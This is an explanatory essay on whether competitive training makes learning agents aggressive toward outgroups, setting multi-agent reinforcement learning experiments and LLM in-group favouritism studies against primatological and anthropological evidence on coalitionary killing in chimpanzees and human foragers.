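# Do competitive training environments breed intergroup aggression in learning agents?

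## What would count as intergroup aggression in a learning agent

Intergroup aggression is harm that people or animals do to others because they belong to a different group. Examples include raids between neighbouring villages and chimpanzees killing members of other communities. Evolutionary theorists disagree about its origins. Some hold that competition between groups selected for coalitional violence, so that hostility to outsiders and generosity to insiders evolved together. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) traces this idea back to Darwin. Others reply that killing between groups is rare, recent or a flexible response to circumstances.

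Experimenters can study the dispute in artificial learning agents while controlling the food supply, the number of rivals and the penalty for attacking. A learning agent is a program whose behaviour changes with experience, usually so as to earn more reward. Engineers have trained many of the best-known agents by having them compete against each other at Go, the video games Dota and StarCraft, and simulated hide-and-seek. If competition bred violence between groups of apes, it might do something similar in learning agents, but the analogy could fail at several points.

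In Baker's (2020) *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, three simulated agents shared an arena with enough food for two. Each could eat or strike another agent to lower its health, and agents that died returned after a pause. After training in which the agents shared rewards in random proportions, up to 90% of the deaths in a test episode fell on a single agent. Baker interpreted this as two agents forming a coalition and mostly keeping the third away from the food. Nobody had assigned teams for the test, and killing earned no reward. Two agents seem to have worked together to harm the third, but it is much less clear that this was intergroup aggression, because they may not have been a group in the sense that a village is.

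### Agents, rewards and games

At each time step, an agent receives an observation, which may cover only part of the environment, and outputs an action. The environment then changes and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Learning adjusts the policy by trial and error, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

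In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents go through this loop in one environment, and each is part of the others' surroundings. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used independent learners in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. As a rival learns, such an agent experiences only an environment that keeps changing, and it doesn't reason about what the rival is learning.

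The usual mathematical description is the Markov game. It consists of:

- a set of states;
- an observation function, which gives each player its own partial view of the state;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and everyone's actions;
- a reward function r_i for each player i.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and actions, with no further help from the past. Player i tries to maximise its expected long-term payoff,

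V_i = E[ Σ δ^t · r_i(s_t, a_t) ],

where s_t is the state at time t, a_t is the set of actions that all players take, and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. (Most papers write γ for the discount factor, but that letter has another job below.) With δ at 0.99, the default that Leibo and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. So an attack that earns nothing now can still raise V_i, if it leaves more food for later.

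Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) list Go, chess, poker and video games among its successes in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, combined self-play with search and deep learning (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). The opponent improves whenever the learner does, so the contest stays hard. Teammates and opponents run the same network, or versions of it, so any hostility towards the other group has to depend on something the agent can observe, such as a colour, a position or a memory of earlier encounters.

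### Three things that go by the name of competition

A game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever they do, and general-sum otherwise. In a zero-sum game with two players, whatever lowers the rival's score raises one's own by the same amount, so an agent gains by harming its rival. With three or more players, harming a rival doesn't guarantee a gain, because if A attacks C, what C loses may all go to B. The designer chooses whether the rewards are zero-sum, and could often have chosen differently. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes two agents playing the video game Pong under different reward schemes, some of which led them to compete and others to collaborate.

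Scarcity is a property of the simulated environment. In Gathering, a game that Leibo and colleagues built, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and an apple grows back after a set delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Firing the beam earns no points, so the only reason to use it is to keep the rival from collecting apples. The game is general-sum because two players who spend the whole episode shooting at each other leave apples uncollected and both score lower.

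In rivalry between teams, the designer sets the groups in advance. *MAgent* (2017), a platform for simulating very large numbers of agents, includes a gathering game, in which individuals can kill one another over limited food, and a battle game, in which two armies of hundreds try to eliminate each other. An agent that attacks the opposing army in the battle game is doing what its designers asked for. This behavior is worth studying, but it provides little evidence about whether agents would have formed sides by themselves.

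Baker's arena had scarcity but no zero-sum score, and no teams at test time. Much confusion comes from applying results from one kind of setting to another. For example, success at a two-player board game is not evidence of how agents treat a third party.

Scarcity can also produce a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, or fears being exploited, though all do better if all cooperate. Game theorists write it with four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S, the "sucker" payoff, is what that cooperator gets. The game is a social dilemma when

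- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- and either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Three textbook games, with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues give, show how greed and fear come apart.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
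|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Gathering, greed is the temptation to remove the rival and take every apple, and fear is the prospect of the rival doing it first. An agent may shoot for either reason. By contrast, the players in a two-player zero-sum game such as chess can't both gain by cooperating, and a symmetric game of this kind can never be a social dilemma. If both players behave alike, they get equal payoffs that sum to zero, so R and P are both 0 and the first inequality fails.

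In a game that lasts a thousand steps, cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than of a single move. Leibo and colleagues therefore sorted trained policies into peaceful and aggressive ones, played them against each other, and averaged the rewards to estimate R, S, T and P.

### Aggression as an effect

Aggression here means an act that lowers another agent's payoff or its ability to act, whatever the attacker's inner state. The definition leaves out anger and intent because most of these programs have nothing measurable that corresponds to them. Leibo and colleagues note that their agents have no internal variables directly matching the factors that social psychologists use to explain cooperation. They measured aggressiveness as the number of times a player fired the beam per unit of time in which both players were in the game.

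Taken literally, the definition is too broad because it includes eating the last apple, which lowers the other player's payoff but which few people would call an attack. In practice, experimenters count actions that directly affect the other agent, such as a hit or a removal, and exclude ordinary consumption. Counting all shots is also flawed because it includes misses.

Language models complicate this a little, because researchers can look inside them for something like hostility. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), researchers told a model to respond to members of another group with hostility, then without it, and took the average difference in the model's internal activity. Adding or subtracting that pattern in new scenarios changed how hostile the model's replies were, so an internal state of this kind can affect behavior. But the researchers found the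 pattern by asking for hostile replies, which leaves open whether competition would produce it. Defining aggression by its effects at least allows a language model to be compared with a grid-world agent that has a few dozen artificial neurons per layer.

### Lone attackers, coalitions and outsiders

A lone attacker harms a rival for its own advantage, while coalitional aggression requires two or more agents to coordinate for joint advantage. Counting deaths is not enough to show coordination. Two agents may both attack a third because it is the weakest target in reach, and each might do the same if the other were absent.

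An agent's treatment of its partner can show whether the two have a real coalition. Suppose Alice and Bob have driven off Eve, Bob is injured, and Eve comes back at full health. Alice could now gain in the short run by turning on Bob. Baker presents this case as the heart of the dilemma. If Alice sticks with Bob despite the immediate gain from betraying him, they have a real coalition.

Intergroup aggression also requires that attacks depend on the target's group membership when strength, position and past conduct are held equal. Eve might be "the outsider", or she might just be whichever agent lost the first fight. Baker's death counts fit both readings. The experiment is therefore good evidence of aggression and fair evidence of a coalition, but it doesn't show whether the aggression was intergroup.

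Even a visible team colour may not amount to a group. In the grid world of Leibo and colleagues, each player sees itself in blue, its teammates in light blue and its opponents in red. A player's colour depends on its relation to the observer, so the same player would be red to its opponents and light blue to its teammates.

The minimal-group allocation task is psychologists' standard test of whether group membership alone affects how people treat others. An experimenter randomly assigns participants to two meaningless groups, A and B, and asks each participant to divide resources between one recipient from each group. People often favour the recipient from their own group. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) applies this task to agents built on language models. Favouring a member of one's own group is very different from wanting to hurt an outsider, but everyday language doesn't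 clearly distinguish the two.

### Favour, neglect and hate in one equation

Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, who went on to measure these preferences in people caught up in real rivalries, separate them with a utility function:

u = x + αx_i + γx_o

Here x is the agent's own payoff, x_i the payoff of a representative in-group member, and x_o that of a representative out-group member. The weight α is positive for an altruist, zero for a selfish agent and negative for a spiteful one. The agent favours insiders if γ < α, treats both groups alike if γ = α and favours outsiders if γ > α. It is hostile to outsiders if γ < 0, indifferent to them if γ = 0 and altruistic towards them if γ > 0. Parochialism, valuing insiders' welfare above outsiders', requires only γ < α. Parochial altruism in the full sense, costly help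 to one's own group together with hostility to others, requires α > 0 and γ < 0.

An invented example shows what the weights do. An agent can keep its resources, split them across both groups, put them in a pool for its own group, or raid the other group. The brackets give the payoffs (x, x_i, x_o), and the cells give u. The raid has two versions, which differ in how much the agent gives up, and only one is available at a time.

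| Agent | α | γ | Keep (10, 0, 0) | Split (6, 5, 5) | Pool (6, 8, 0) | Costly raid (5, 8, −8) | Profitable raid (7, 8, −8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Favours insiders, some regard for outsiders | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 14 | 9 | 11 |
| Neglects outsiders | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| Hates outsiders | 1 | −0.5 | 10 | 8.5 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

The selfish agent keeps everything in both cases. The agent with some regard for outsiders uses the pool both times, even when raiding would bring in more, though an agent with α and γ both at 1 would choose the split. The neglectful agent gives no weight to the 8 points of damage, so it pools when raiding would lose it a point and raids when raiding would gain it a point. Only the hater raids at a loss. The test can miss weak hate, because the hater gives up one point to do eight points of damage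 and will do so only when γ is below −1/8.

If the raider's own take rises to 11, all four agents in the table raid, including the selfish one, so the raid does not show which kind of agent carried it out. Most observed violence, among animals as well as programs, is ambiguous in the same way. Böhm and colleagues make a related point about a common laboratory game in which the only way to help one's group is to harm the other. A player who contributes may care a lot about insiders or very little about outsiders, and the contribution alone does not show which. A better game adds a harmless way of helping insiders, like the pool above. Rusch and colleagues report an experiment with that option in which people still chose to benefit their group at the expense of a defenceless out-group, which is much closer to evidence of hate.

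For a learning agent, the distinction between reward and policy also matters. Most programs in this literature learn from their own reward alone, so α and γ are zero in the objective by construction. (Baker mixed in other agents' rewards during training, but not in the tests.) The learned policy may still make choices that look like favour or hate, if helping a partner or hitting a stranger tended to lead to more reward later in training. Estimates of α and γ for such an agent therefore summarise its choices and are not evidence of a motive stored in the program.

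### Five claims

The argument that competitive training breeds intergroup aggression runs through five claims:

1. Competition makes harming rivals pay.
2. Learning agents discover that it pays.
3. They learn to do the harm in coalitions.
4. The coalitions harden into groups that target outsiders as outsiders.
5. The behaviour outlasts the competition that produced it.

If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has only about a one in three chance. Individual claims can still matter if the whole argument fails. For example, a lone agent that stayed aggressive after food became plentiful would support claim 5 even though no groups were involved, and it would be a problem in its own right.

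Claim 1 is about the environment. Researchers can test it by playing aggressive policies against peaceful ones and measuring whether the aggressor earns more than it would if both sides were peaceful (T > R). The claim fails wherever attacking loses more reward than it gains, or where food grows back faster than one agent can eat it. Two-player zero-sum games provide no evidence for or against the claim because it is true of them by definition.

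If claim 2 is right, the attack rate should climb during training where attacking increases an agent's reward and stay low where it doesn't, with no reward for the hit itself. Leibo and colleagues' agents start by choosing at random among eight actions, one of which fires the beam, so an untrained agent fires on about one step in eight. A trained agent that fires less than that has learned to hold back. An environment where aggression increases reward but ordinary learners keep failing to discover it would count against the claim. This might happen because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to an apple.

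Claim 3 requires more joint attacks than independent attackers would produce, and partners who spare each other even when this puts them at a disadvantage. Competition alone may well produce only what claim 2 describes. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reports that standard independent learners fail to form alliances, and when Baker trained purely selfish agents, deaths were spread almost evenly across all three.

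Claim 4 is the hardest to test, because a group's label, its members' shared history and each member's own record usually occur together. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) separates them. Language-model agents play ten rounds of a sharing game in arbitrarily named groups. Each agent then divides points under conditions that differ in one respect: whether the history is present, whether the labels are present, or whether the recipients are known partners or labelled strangers. The claim predicts that agents' treatment of a group's known members will carry over to strangers with the same label. If treatment instead depends on each individual's record, the claim loses its main support.

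Such a test must also make the agent give up points of its own to act on its preference. In gpt-4.1-mini, the label alone produced 6.2 points of favouritism out of 10 when the agent gave up nothing by giving, but 1.8 when it could keep the points for itself. Even a large favouritism effect would show only that γ is below α. To show that γ is below zero, the test must find that the agent gives up its own points to do damage.

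Another approach is to change which agents belong to which group. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) describes twelve agents in three groups of four, linked by their rewards. Partway through training, two agents swap groups and the rewards change immediately. If old partners kept favouring each other after the swap, the group would be affecting their behaviour beyond the incentive that created it. If the agents regrouped as fast as they could relearn, "coalition" would describe little more than the reward scheme.

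Claim 5 is about disposition, a tendency that persists when the agent leaves the environment in which it learned. The obvious test is to move an agent trained under scarcity to an environment with plentiful food and compare it with an agent trained in plenty for just as long. If learning is switched off after the move, some aggression is almost guaranteed to carry over, since the policy cannot change and its inputs may not indicate that food is now abundant. If learning continues, the test should measure how long the attacks take to fade. Aggression that disappears within a few peaceful episodes is closer to a habit fitted to its surroundings than to a disposition, which is roughly what the sceptics say about aggression in chimpanzees and people.

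## Is killing by groups an adaptation? Chimpanzees, foragers and the price of attack

Theorists who think selection favoured killing between groups base much of their case on how little risk the killers can face. In *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing* (1999), Wrangham, an anthropologist who had studied chimpanzees in Tanzania, proposed the imbalance-of-power hypothesis to explain why chimpanzees, wolves and humans kill adults of neighbouring groups when most territorial animals only chase them away.

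### When an attack pays

The argument in Wrangham's *Killer species* (2004) has five steps:

1. Neighbouring communities of chimpanzees compete for land, food and mates, and a larger territory feeds more young.
2. The members of a community don't stay together. They travel in parties that keep changing in size.
3. A party of several males therefore sometimes comes across a neighbour who is alone.
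4. Some of the attackers hold the victim's hands and feet while others bite and beat him, so they run almost no risk themselves.
5. The neighbours now have one defender fewer. The killers' community wins more of its later contests, takes more land and raises more young.

Selection can favor attacks even if chimpanzees don't understand their benefits. It acts on a behavior's average results, so a male who joins an attack because he finds it exciting will do as well as one who joins to secure next year's fruit.

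Wrangham treats competition for resources as necessary for killing between groups, but not enough to explain it. Redtail monkeys also hold territories and would presumably eat better in bigger ones, but they don't kill their neighbours. They live in fairly stable groups, so a monkey is seldom alone when rivals turn up. Wrangham thinks the species that do kill differ because they can sometimes do so at little risk to themselves.

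For a single attacker, the attack pays when

s · b > q · C

Here s is the chance that the attack kills the victim, b is the attacker's later benefit from having one fewer rival, q is the attacker's own chance of a serious wound, and C is the harm such a wound does to the attacker. As an invented example, suppose that b is 1 point, C is 50 points, and a victim can wound at most one attacker. In a bigger gang, each attacker is then less likely to be wounded, and the gang can hold the victim down better.

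| Attackers per victim | Chance of a kill (s) | Chance that the victim wounds someone | Risk to each attacker (q) | Net result for each attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90 | 4% | 0.5% | +0.65 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 5% | 1% | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 12% | 4% | −1.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 20% | 20% | −9.80 |

Doubling the value of a dead rival, as a food shortage might, only moves the result at parity from −9.8 to −9.6. At eight to one, attacking is worthwhile as long as b is above about 0.28. The result depends almost entirely on the odds, but only because a wound harms the attacker much more than one rival's death benefits it. That is plausible for an animal that has to climb for its food, but it may well be false in a simulation, where an agent that loses a fight often comes back after a pause. Attacking could then be worthwhile at one against one, and claim 1 (competition makes harming rivals worthwhile)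 would hold for a reason that has little to do with chimpanzees.

The benefit in step 5 goes to the whole community, including males who stayed away from the attack. If the others would succeed without him, a male saves a quarter of a point by skipping the eight-to-one attack, compared with 10 points for skipping a fight between equal sides. So the hypothesis requires very little self-sacrifice. Wrangham and Glowacki (2012), in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers*, found no reports of chimpanzees rewarding males who joined attacks or punishing those who didn't, which makes sense if attackers risk little.

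When parties are evenly matched, chimpanzees mostly make noise. Wrangham describes males charging back and forth and screaming for as long as 45 minutes, with an occasional slap. When researchers played a strange male's call to wild parties, only those with at least three adult males approached. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports an estimate that parties choose to contest when they outnumber the strangers by about 1.5 to 1. Approaching a stranger is very different from killing him, but the chimpanzees are clearly judging numbers in some way.

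Wolves provide a further hint. In Denali National Park in Alaska, 90% of the killings between packs happened in winter, when a lone wolf was forty times as likely as in summer to meet a party of three or more. (Winter differs from summer in other ways too, so this is suggestive at best.)

### Who kills whom

Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, including Wrangham, ran the largest test of these ideas on chimpanzees in *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies* (2014). They pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities, observed for a combined 426 years, and from four communities of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relative. The chimpanzee records contained 152 killings. Observers saw 58, inferred 41 from strong evidence such as bodies, and only suspected the other 53, so most of the analysis uses the 99 firmer cases. Records from 15 of the 18 chimpanzee communities included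 killings, compared with a single suspected case among the bonobos.

Males made up 92% of the attackers. In the 30 killings between communities for which the numbers on both sides were known, attackers outnumbered defenders by a median of eight to one. The ratio ranged from 1 to 32, so killings at even odds happen but are unusual.

The victim came from another community in 62 of the 99 cases, even though chimpanzees live alongside their own community every day and hardly ever meet their neighbours. At Kanyawara, in Uganda, observers recorded meetings between communities on 1.9% of days. If that figure were typical, chimpanzees would kill outsiders nearly 90 times as often as insiders per day of contact. Members of a chimpanzee's own community are often alone and outnumbered too, so vulnerability can't fully explain why outsiders are killed. This is fairly good evidence for the animal version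 of claim 4, that attackers target outsiders because they are outsiders, although outsiders are also strangers and the count can't separate the two explanations.

*Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* proposes a reason other than hatred for why group membership matters so much. To gang up on a member of their own community, chimpanzees would have to agree on a victim and on who is on which side, and they can't share plans well enough to do that. When they raid another community, any outsider is a possible victim, so they don't need to agree on one. On this account, the group boundary matters mainly because it helps attackers coordinate. If that is right, claims 3 and 4 are more closely linked than they first appear, since agents that can't communicate might find it easier to form coalitions against a visible out-group than against one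 of their own.

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether adaptive factors or human disturbance better explained why some communities killed more than others. They measured disturbance by whether people had ever fed the chimpanzees, the size of the protected area, and a disturbance score assigned by each site's director. The adaptive factors were the number of adult males, the population density, and whether the chimpanzees belonged to the eastern or western population. The best of 16 statistical models used only the number of males and density, and it had 6.8 times as much support as the model with the three human-impact measures. The highest killing rate was at Ngogo, a fairly undisturbed site in Uganda where nobody had fed the animals, while no killings occurred at Bossou, the site that people had altered most.

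The regression is fragile, though. Only density has a clear effect if Ngogo is left out, and only the number of males does if the suspected killings or the bonobos are added. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports a newer case that fits neither predictor. One community at Loango in Gabon killed 0.8 neighbours a year, second only to Ngogo's 1.38, although it had just seven or eight adult males and about one chimpanzee per square kilometre. Killings could also rise with the number of males simply because there are more potential killers. The study's evidence on who attacks whom, and at what odds, is stronger than its regression.

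### Do the killers gain?

Step 5 of the hypothesis was long the least tested. The best evidence now comes from *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025). Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 neighbours, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they moved into that area, enlarging their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

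Females gave birth to 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. An infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. Wood and colleagues checked whether a more fruitful forest could explain these changes, but found no increase in the share of trees bearing fruit. The males who did nearly all of the killing shared in the gain, because males of the community fathered all of its infants.

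These are big effects, but they come from one community before and after one event. The estimated hazard of infant death was 5.7 times higher before the expansion, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 21.5, so the true effect could be modest or enormous. Showing that killing benefited the Ngogo chimpanzees also doesn't show that selection shaped chimpanzees to kill, because a behaviour can be useful today without having evolved for that benefit. The study does support claim 1 well, for real animals competing over real food.

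### Ferguson's objections

Brian Ferguson, an anthropologist at Rutgers University who studies war, thinks that what people have done to chimpanzees best explains the killings observers have recorded. He set out his objections to Wilson and colleagues in a Scientific American guest post, *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*. One objection is that their measures are too crude to detect an effect of people even if there is one. Logging destroyed chimpanzee food at some sites, but at Budongo in Uganda the trees that grew back after logging bore more food than the hardwoods they replaced. A four-point scale of habitat disturbance does not distinguish these cases. The score also included the loss of large predators, which Ferguson has never found to affect violence.

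His more troubling point is that the killings were clustered. Excluding infants, Wilson and colleagues' data include 29 observed or inferred killings between communities. Seventeen (59%) came from ten years at two sites, Gombe in the 1970s and Ngogo from 2002 to 2006. That is 1.7 killings a year during the two conflicts and 0.03 a year in the other 416 years of observation. If chimpanzees have an evolved tendency to kill neighbours, they act on it very rarely.

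Horgan's later post, *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are “Adaptive”*, describes how Ferguson tried to test step 5. If killing evolved to weaken rivals, he reasoned, chimpanzees should kill more outside males than males of their own community. Counting infants whose sex was known, he found that rivals had a net loss of nine males in 426 years, and none if he left out the nine years with the most killings.

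This subtraction doesn't work as a test. A male who kills a competitor for rank inside his own community may be serving an entirely different purpose, and that killing doesn't cancel what another community gained from a raid hundreds of miles away. The clustering is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis either, since chimpanzees rarely meet their neighbours and even more rarely meet one alone. A better test would measure the share of safe opportunities that end in an attack, which can't be calculated from killings per year of observation, however the two sides divide them up.

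Wilson and most of his co-authors answered in Horgan's *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*. There was evidence of killing at seven of the eight chimpanzee sites where people had never fed the animals, and the two highest rates came from such sites. At Gombe, baboons had lived for decades beside the same researchers and disturbances, and no one had seen them kill in gangs. Feeding hadn't led the bonobos at Wamba to kill either. I think the researchers' best reply is that human disturbance doesn't explain why attackers are mostly male, mostly target outsiders and mostly wait for good odds.

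The two sides have moved closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Wilson and colleagues granted that nobody had settled whether the violence is adaptive, and Ferguson granted that chimpanzees can kill neighbours without any human influence. He has since widened his case in a book. In Horgan's interview *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes* (2025), he says that war-like series of killings occurred only twice in nearly 500 years of observation, and that intense violence follows specific disruptions such as feeding, habitat loss and human diseases. A third series had taken place at Ngogo by then, though the full study of it appeared only in 2026.

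### The Ngogo split

Researchers began following the Ngogo chimpanzees in 1995. For two decades the animals formed a single community, which grew to about 200. Within it, they associated in two loose clusters, Western and Central. According to *When former friends become enemies*, about 29% of individuals switched clusters from one year to the next, and 44% of infants born between 2004 and 2014 had parents from different clusters.

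On 24 June 2015 a Western party approached a Central one. Normally the two would have mingled and then parted. This time the Western chimpanzees went quiet when they heard the others, then ran away, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. Aaron Sandel, the primatologist who was watching, told Scientific American that nobody had seen anything like it there before (*Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*).

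Sandel, He and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*, used 30 years of observations and an analysis of the animals' social networks to trace what followed. Three statistical methods put the sharpest change in 2015. By 2017 the clusters lived in largely separate ranges and patrolled the border. By 2018 members of different clusters no longer had friendly relationships or bred with each other. The Western group then had 83 members and the Central group 107, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*.

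From 2018 to 2024, the Western chimpanzees, the smaller group, made 24 attacks on the Central group and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Another 14 adolescent or adult Central males disappeared in those years without having looked ill, and some may have been killed too. Sandel's team has since recorded at least two more attacks on Central males.

Sandel suspects several causes. The community was unusually large, males were competing over food and mates, the alpha male had changed, and disease had killed adults who linked the two clusters. Ngogo's earlier conquests may also have helped to divide the community, though this is conjecture. It had 154 members in early 2010, soon after it took its neighbours' land, and the baby boom that followed helped to make it so large.

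The split is awkward for Ferguson's argument because nobody had fed these chimpanzees. In the only earlier case, at Gombe in the 1970s, researchers had given the chimpanzees bananas, so critics could attribute the split to the feeding. But Ferguson also counts human diseases as disruptions, so it matters to his argument whether the disease that killed the adults who had linked the two groups came from humans.

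Sandel and colleagues stress that the Ngogo case also weakens the theory that people fight wars mainly because of differences in language, religion or ethnicity. The Ngogo chimpanzees had no such markers, so lethal hostility between groups can start without them. This doesn't show that markers are unimportant among people.

The imbalance-of-power hypothesis is consistent with these attacks but doesn't fully explain them. It concerns the odds in a particular encounter, so a community of 83 can safely attack one of 107 if it catches the larger community's members alone. But the larger community should have had at least as many chances to do the same, and the hypothesis alone doesn't explain why only the smaller community attacked, or why years of friendship didn't stop it. Jacob Negrey, a co-author, said in the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division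 and collective violence* (2026) that decades of friendly contact had in some cases failed to prevent lethal violence.

For claim 4, Ngogo resembles the experiment that moves agents between groups and tests whether old partners still favour each other. The old ties weakened only gradually, over about three years, which suggests that they were more than a moment-by-moment response to incentives. Sandel thinks the new group identities overrode the old friendships. A more cautious reading is that the friendships had already lapsed when the killing started, and that chimpanzees attack animals they no longer spend time with. Group membership and familiarity changed together, so we can't tell from the record which reading is right.

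Sandel has cautioned against calling the conflict a civil war, though he gave no reason in the university's announcement and hasn't been consistent. The abstract of his own paper puts the split in the context of civil war, and he used the term when he spoke to Scientific American. One good reason for caution is that human civil wars are usually fought over who will govern a state to which both sides belong. By 2018 the Ngogo chimpanzees had separate territories and no longer shared anything to govern.

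### War among foragers

Evidence from chimpanzees can't settle how selection shaped people, so researchers usually turn to hunter-gatherers, on the assumption that they live more like our ancestors than farmers do. Wrangham put the median death rate from killing between chimpanzee communities at 140 per 100,000 a year, and the average rate from war in 12 hunter-gatherer societies at 165. The average for 20 societies of small-scale farmers was 595.

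Eight years later, Wrangham and Glowacki conceded that the seemingly impressive match between chimpanzees and foragers can't support strong conclusions. The compilations mix fights between bands of one society with wars between societies, and they include foragers who lived next to farmers. We can therefore conclude very little from them about nomadic foragers surrounded by other nomadic foragers, the situation that matters for most of human evolution.

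Surveys of how many forager societies fought wars are even less help. Wrangham and Glowacki list four surveys that found war in 78% to 92% of societies, and another that found it rare or absent in 73%. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as war. The anthropologist Douglas Fry classed the Andaman Islanders, in the Bay of Bengal, as a people without war because they did not fight on a large scale. The economist Samuel Bowles defines war as any relationship in which coalitions from one group try to injure members of another. By his definition, the Jarawa and the Bea, two Andaman societies, were permanently at war because they fought whenever they met.

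Bowles argued in 2009 that war among ancestral foragers could have favoured people who took deadly risks for their group, an idea that he and Jung-Kyoo Choi had earlier explored in a simulation. Fry and Patrik Söderberg studied lethal aggression in mobile forager bands in 2013, and Ferguson cites their work as evidence that war was less common among such bands than Wrangham supposes. Bowles counts war deaths while Fry and Söderberg count lethal events, so they could both be right. If a region has nine personal quarrels that each kill one person and one raid that kills ten, war accounts for 10% of the lethal events and 53% of the deaths. Researchers need the count of deaths to judge how strongly war could have shaped human evolution, and the count of events to judge what foragers typically fought about.

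The absence of early archaeological signs of group killing is weak evidence against large battles and even weaker evidence against raids. The biologist Robert Sapolsky, whose case John Horgan summarises in Scientific American's *Chimp Guy Knocks Baboon Guy's Upbeat View of Human War*, points out that archaeologists' earliest unambiguous sign of people killing in groups is a mass grave at most 14,000 years old. Ferguson likewise finds that collective violence generally came late and grew with dense, settled and unequal societies, although in some places it began before farming. But mass graves are the wrong thing to look for if the hypothesis is right. Andaman raiders aimed to kill one or two people and leave, and thousands of years of such raids might leave no mass graves.

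Human raiders seem to share the chimpanzee preference for low-risk victories, with surprise partly substituting for greater numbers. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, who are farmers with an exceptionally violent history, the raiding histories of 95 warriors contained no report of an attacker dying or suffering a serious injury in a raid. Attacking was much riskier in western Alaska. In 58 recorded fights between societies there, the attackers won 40 and lost 16, and the losers mostly died.

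A loss rate of 28% is many times the rate at which the attack in the table above stops being worthwhile, so something else must have kept Alaskan men fighting. Wrangham and Glowacki think it was culture, because societies honoured brave warriors, trained boys for war and ridiculed men who were afraid. Proponents of parochial altruism think people evolved a willingness to take such risks. The two explanations agree about safe raids and differ only about dangerous ones, so a count of war deaths can't show which is right.

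Some wars may have had a purpose other than eliminating rivals. *From Spears to M-16s*, a study of 300 years of warfare among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, sets out a competing "balance of power" hypothesis, in which groups retaliate to restore parity and resume trading. On that view, a weakened neighbour is partly a loss, because neighbours are also partners in exchange and marriage, so b in the condition above could be negative.

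### An urge to kill, or a sense of when it pays

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two ideas. One is that selection gave chimpanzees, and perhaps people, a specific urge to kill outsiders whenever they can do so at little risk to themselves. The other is that selection gave them more general abilities, such as judging numbers, keeping allies and defending food, which they use to kill when circumstances reward it. Ferguson rejects the first idea but is fairly comfortable with the second. Wrangham defends the first, but he predicts little violence when power is balanced. He has also rejected the inference that behaviour with a biological basis must be inevitable.

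Both ideas predict attacks when the attackers outnumber their victim eight to one. But when a party with plenty to eat meets a lone neighbour, animals with the urge should attack anyway, because having one fewer rival will help later, while animals that respond to present competition should let him go. The urge better explains border patrols, since males go out of their way to look for neighbours and sometimes push deep into their land. The evidence on food is more ambiguous. At Kanyawara, communities met most often when important fruits were abundant near the border, so food was plentiful, but there was also something worth fighting over.

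Gorillas offer a useful test of the idea that group attacks come from a specialised urge. Rosenbaum, Vecellio and Stoinski (2016), in *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas*, describe three cases in which whole groups attacked outside males much as chimpanzees do. Observers had never seen this until about a quarter of the population was living in large groups with three or more males. Mountain gorillas aren't territorial and compete little over food. Unless their ancestors also lived in such groups, selection is unlikely to have prepared them specifically for group attacks. More likely, they already had the traits such an attack requires, and living in larger groups brought them out.

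*Origins of violence*, a comparison across primate species, found that species with more frequent mild aggression have no greater potential to kill. This suggests that killing is not just an extreme form of everyday aggression. Experiments that count shots or shoves should be read with the same caution, because an agent that often fires at its rivals may be no more likely to join in eliminating one.

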